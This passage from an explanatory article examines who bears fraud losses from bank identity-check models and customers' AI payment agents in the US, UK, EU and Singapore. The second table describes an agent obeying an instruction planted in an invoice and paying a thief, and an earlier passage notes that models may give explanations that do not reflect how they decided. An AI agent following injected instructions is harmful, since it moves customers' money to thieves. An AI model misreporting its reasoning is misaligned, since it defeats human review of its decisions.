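Neither reading of EFTA would help customers much if they make the payment themselves. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit by a man who accused Citibank of ignoring warning signs in a romance scam that cost his family trusts nearly $4 million, according to Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*. State law may offer another route. According to Pape's (2026) *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit*, a New York judge has refused to dismiss the attorney general's case against the operator of Zelle, the US banks' instant payment network, over more than $1 billion in scams.

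Britain makes banks pay for many of these scams. Under rules that took effect on October 7, 2024, the sending bank must normally reimburse a tricked consumer up to £85,000, usually within five business days. It may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but neither exception applies if the customer's vulnerability contributed to the scam. The bank that received the money then pays half of the reimbursement.

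That half share would make bad identity proofing more expensive for the bank. Suppose each of the 250 fraudulent accounts that the hypothetical bank opens in a year received $20,000 from scam victims. Under a British-style rule, the bank would owe $2.5 million, on top of the $1 million it already loses. In the United States, the victims would bear most of that $2.5 million loss.

On November 27, 2025, the European Union's Council and Parliament provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation that would shift some fraud losses to banks. Banks would have to refund customers tricked by someone posing as their bank, if the customers reported the fraud to the police and the bank. Banks would also be liable if they lacked adequate fraud controls. The regulation has a transition period, so a 2015 directive still governs payments made in 2026. Under that directive, a bank's record that a payment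 passed its checks does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised it.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in effect since December 16, 2024, covers phishing scams in which a customer enters their details on a fake website and a thief uses them. The bank pays the full loss if it failed any of its listed duties. If the bank met them all but a telecoms company failed in its own duties, the telecoms company pays. Otherwise, the customer bears the loss. The bank's duties include sending alerts, imposing a 12-hour delay after someone activates a new digital security token, and stopping or querying payments that rapidly empty a large account.

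| | A thief gets past the bank's model | A swindler tricks the customer into paying |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer, ordinary transfer | Bank, apart from $50 or $500 if reported in time | Customer |
| US business, wire | Customer if the procedure was reasonable and the bank followed it; otherwise bank | Customer |
| United Kingdom, consumer | Bank, apart from up to £35 | The two banks, up to £85,000 |
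| European Union, current directive | Bank, apart from up to €50 | Usually customer |
| Singapore, phishing | Bank or telecoms company if it failed in a listed duty; otherwise customer | Outside the framework |

The duties that Singapore's framework places on banks are easy to check, because a bank can quickly show whether it sent an alert. But none of them covers how easily someone can fool the bank's face check. A bank could meet every duty, accept a fake video and owe nothing under the framework, although the customer could still sue.

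### Customers who were wrongly refused

An honest person whom the model rejects has few rights in the United States, where nobody has a general right to a bank account. If the bank refuses them because of a report from a credit bureau or similar agency, it must say so and name the agency, so that they can correct any mistake. That rule doesn't apply when the bank's own model misjudges a photograph of a genuine licence. The bank must give specific reasons for refusing an overdraft or other credit, but not for refusing an ordinary account.

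A customer whose account the bank freezes has a somewhat better claim. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA), a bank can owe damages if it fails to make a payment that a consumer properly requested. But account contracts usually let the bank hold payments that look suspicious. If the bank has reported the customer to the authorities, federal law forbids it from telling the customer, and staff may refuse to explain anything.

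Regulators can act where individual customers can't. In 2022 the consumer bureau and the OCC fined Bank of America a total of $225 million over its handling of unemployment benefits, after a faulty automated fraud filter froze people's accounts. The same year, the bureau found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because of a faulty filter, and that customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average. Both filters were much simpler than a multimodal model. These cases show that false alarms can be expensive, but only if a regulator pursues them.

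European customers have more rights. Under the EU's data protection law, a person subject to a significant decision made entirely by software can generally request human review, give their side and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit bureau's score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an identity-check supplier's match score might count. In 2025 the court added that a company must explain in understandable terms how it actually used the person's data. That will be difficult for a bank whose model generates plausible explanations that may not reflect how it reached its decision.

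EU residents also have a right to a basic account, and a bank that refuses to open one must give its specific reason in writing unless anti-money-laundering or security rules prevent this. The AI Act's right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not cover most identity checks. Britain relaxed its limits on automated decisions in 2025 but kept a right to human intervention. In either place, human review will help only if the reviewer looks at more than the picture the model rejected.

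These rights rarely lead to much money. If each of the 9,950 honest applicants whom the hypothetical detector flags lost $100 in time and fees, few would sue, even though their losses would total $995,000, almost as much as the bank loses to fraud.

### Recovering the money from the supplier

A bank that has refunded a customer may try to recover the loss from the model's supplier, but its contract will usually stop it from recovering much. Suppliers cap their liability at 12 months of fees, according to American Banker. If the hypothetical bank paid 50 cents for each of its million checks, the cap would be $500,000. An attack that let in all 5,000 fraudulent applicants would cost $20 million, so the bank could recover at most 2.5% of its loss. The foundation model's developer may have a contract with the supplier but not with the bank.

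The supplier's low price partly explains the cap. The 250 ordinary misses cost $1 million, or $1 per application, so a supplier that accepted full liability for them would have to charge about $1.50 per application instead of 50 cents. A bank could offer to pay more in return for a higher cap, at least for losses that follow an unannounced change to the model.

Insurance may not cover the loss. Since January 1, 2026, insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from commercial general liability policies, American Banker reports. Those policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property. A bank would more likely claim for stolen money under a crime or cyber policy, so it needs to know whether those policies contain a similar exclusion.

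The EU's new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover stolen money, and companies can't claim under it. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

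American courts also generally refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in product liability cases. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, allow claims for financial harm, and restrict contracts that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Even if the bill passed, a bank would have to show that the model was defective. A developer that had published how often its model failed against planted instructions could reply that the bank knew the risk and still gave the model too much access.

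### Payments made by a customer's own AI agent

The same question now arises with models the bank neither chose nor tested. Some customers give an AI agent their bank password so it can pay bills or move savings. According to *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026), JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Schwab have all restricted outside agents since mid-October 2026.

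Citi doesn't let outside AI agents log in or make payments, but customers can allow some data services to read their accounts. JPMorgan said it would keep agents out until it had built tools to protect customers. Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

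Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Albu describes a warning from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that agents could move idle cash to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost the banks $47 billion a year. The security concern may still be valid, and regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, but the banks' financial interest is a reason to examine how they divide the losses.

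Citibank's November terms make customers solely responsible for an AI agent's instructions, "even if they exceed or otherwise conflict with any prompts" the customer gave. Citibank also says it has no obligation to investigate whether the agent had authority. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citibank customers are responsible even if someone hacks the agent. It also reports changes at PNC and Citizens. On November 24, Wells Fargo began treating an agent's actions as the customer's own.

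Consumers can't sign away their rights under EFTA, so these terms bind them only as far as the law already does. Under Regulation E, a customer who gives someone a password is responsible for that person's payments, even those that go beyond what the customer allowed, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The rule was written with relatives and colleagues in mind. The table applies it to three ways $3,000 might leave an account through an agent.

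| What happened | The bank's best argument | The customer's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood a request and paid the wrong person | The customer gave it the password and is responsible for its mistakes | The rule concerns people, not software |
| The agent obeyed an instruction planted in an invoice and paid a thief | The agent made the payment with a password the customer had given it | The thief caused the payment and never had the customer's authority |
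| A thief stole the password from the agent's provider | The customer ignored the bank's warning not to share it | The thief had no authority, and carelessness doesn't increase a customer's share |

The bank's case is strongest when the agent made a mistake without being manipulated, and weakest when a thief stole the password and used it directly. The law does not settle who bears the loss when the agent followed a planted instruction. According to Albu, officials believe the rules on authority and liability may need clarifying. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect lawsuits. California is examining whether large banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, as PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported in December.

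### Whether liability makes banks test

The case for relying on liability is that it works however supervisors classify the technology. Under Regulation E, a bank pays for most thefts from consumers whether or not SR 26-2 covers its model. The bank also knows better than an examiner what a test would cost and what it might save. And after the Patco decision, a bank that ignores warnings from its own model knows it could have to refund a business.

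A bank has less incentive to pay for attack testing when someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose a year of testing costs $400,000 and would prevent $1 million in thefts. A bank that bears every loss gains $600,000 by testing. If 70% of the losses fall on customers, because they were tricked or because the money left by business wire, the bank saves only $300,000 and is $100,000 worse off. The bank and its customers together would still gain $600,000.

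Some payouts are also too small to change much. Bank of America agreed to a $2 million settlement with customers whose claims of unauthorised card and cash-machine transactions it had denied (Gendron, 2026, *Who qualifies for the $2 million Bank of America settlement*). That is less than an hour's worth of the bank's 2024 profit, which was about $27 billion.

A bank can even benefit from not reading its software's warnings. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for a credit union that had received about $559,000 in misdirected payments for an account in a different name. Its software had flagged the mismatch, but nobody had read the warnings. Under Article 4A, the credit union was liable only if it actually knew of the mismatch, and unread warnings didn't count as knowledge. In Patco, by contrast, the court ruled against a sending bank for similar neglect.

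A consumer doesn't have to explain how a thief got in to get a refund, so tracing the loss to the model matters less there. It matters a great deal when a bank claims against its supplier, or when a refused applicant wants to show that the model treats people like them unfairly. By then, the supplier may have withdrawn the version that made the decision.

Liability also encourages banks to miss less fraud by flagging more honest people. If the hypothetical bank lowered its threshold to catch 98% of fraud instead of 95%, it would save $600,000 and flag another 19,900 honest people. The bank would come out ahead if each of those people cost it less than about $30. It may well value a prosperous new customer at more than that, but it has much less reason to worry about turning away someone with a small balance, who can seldom claim anything.
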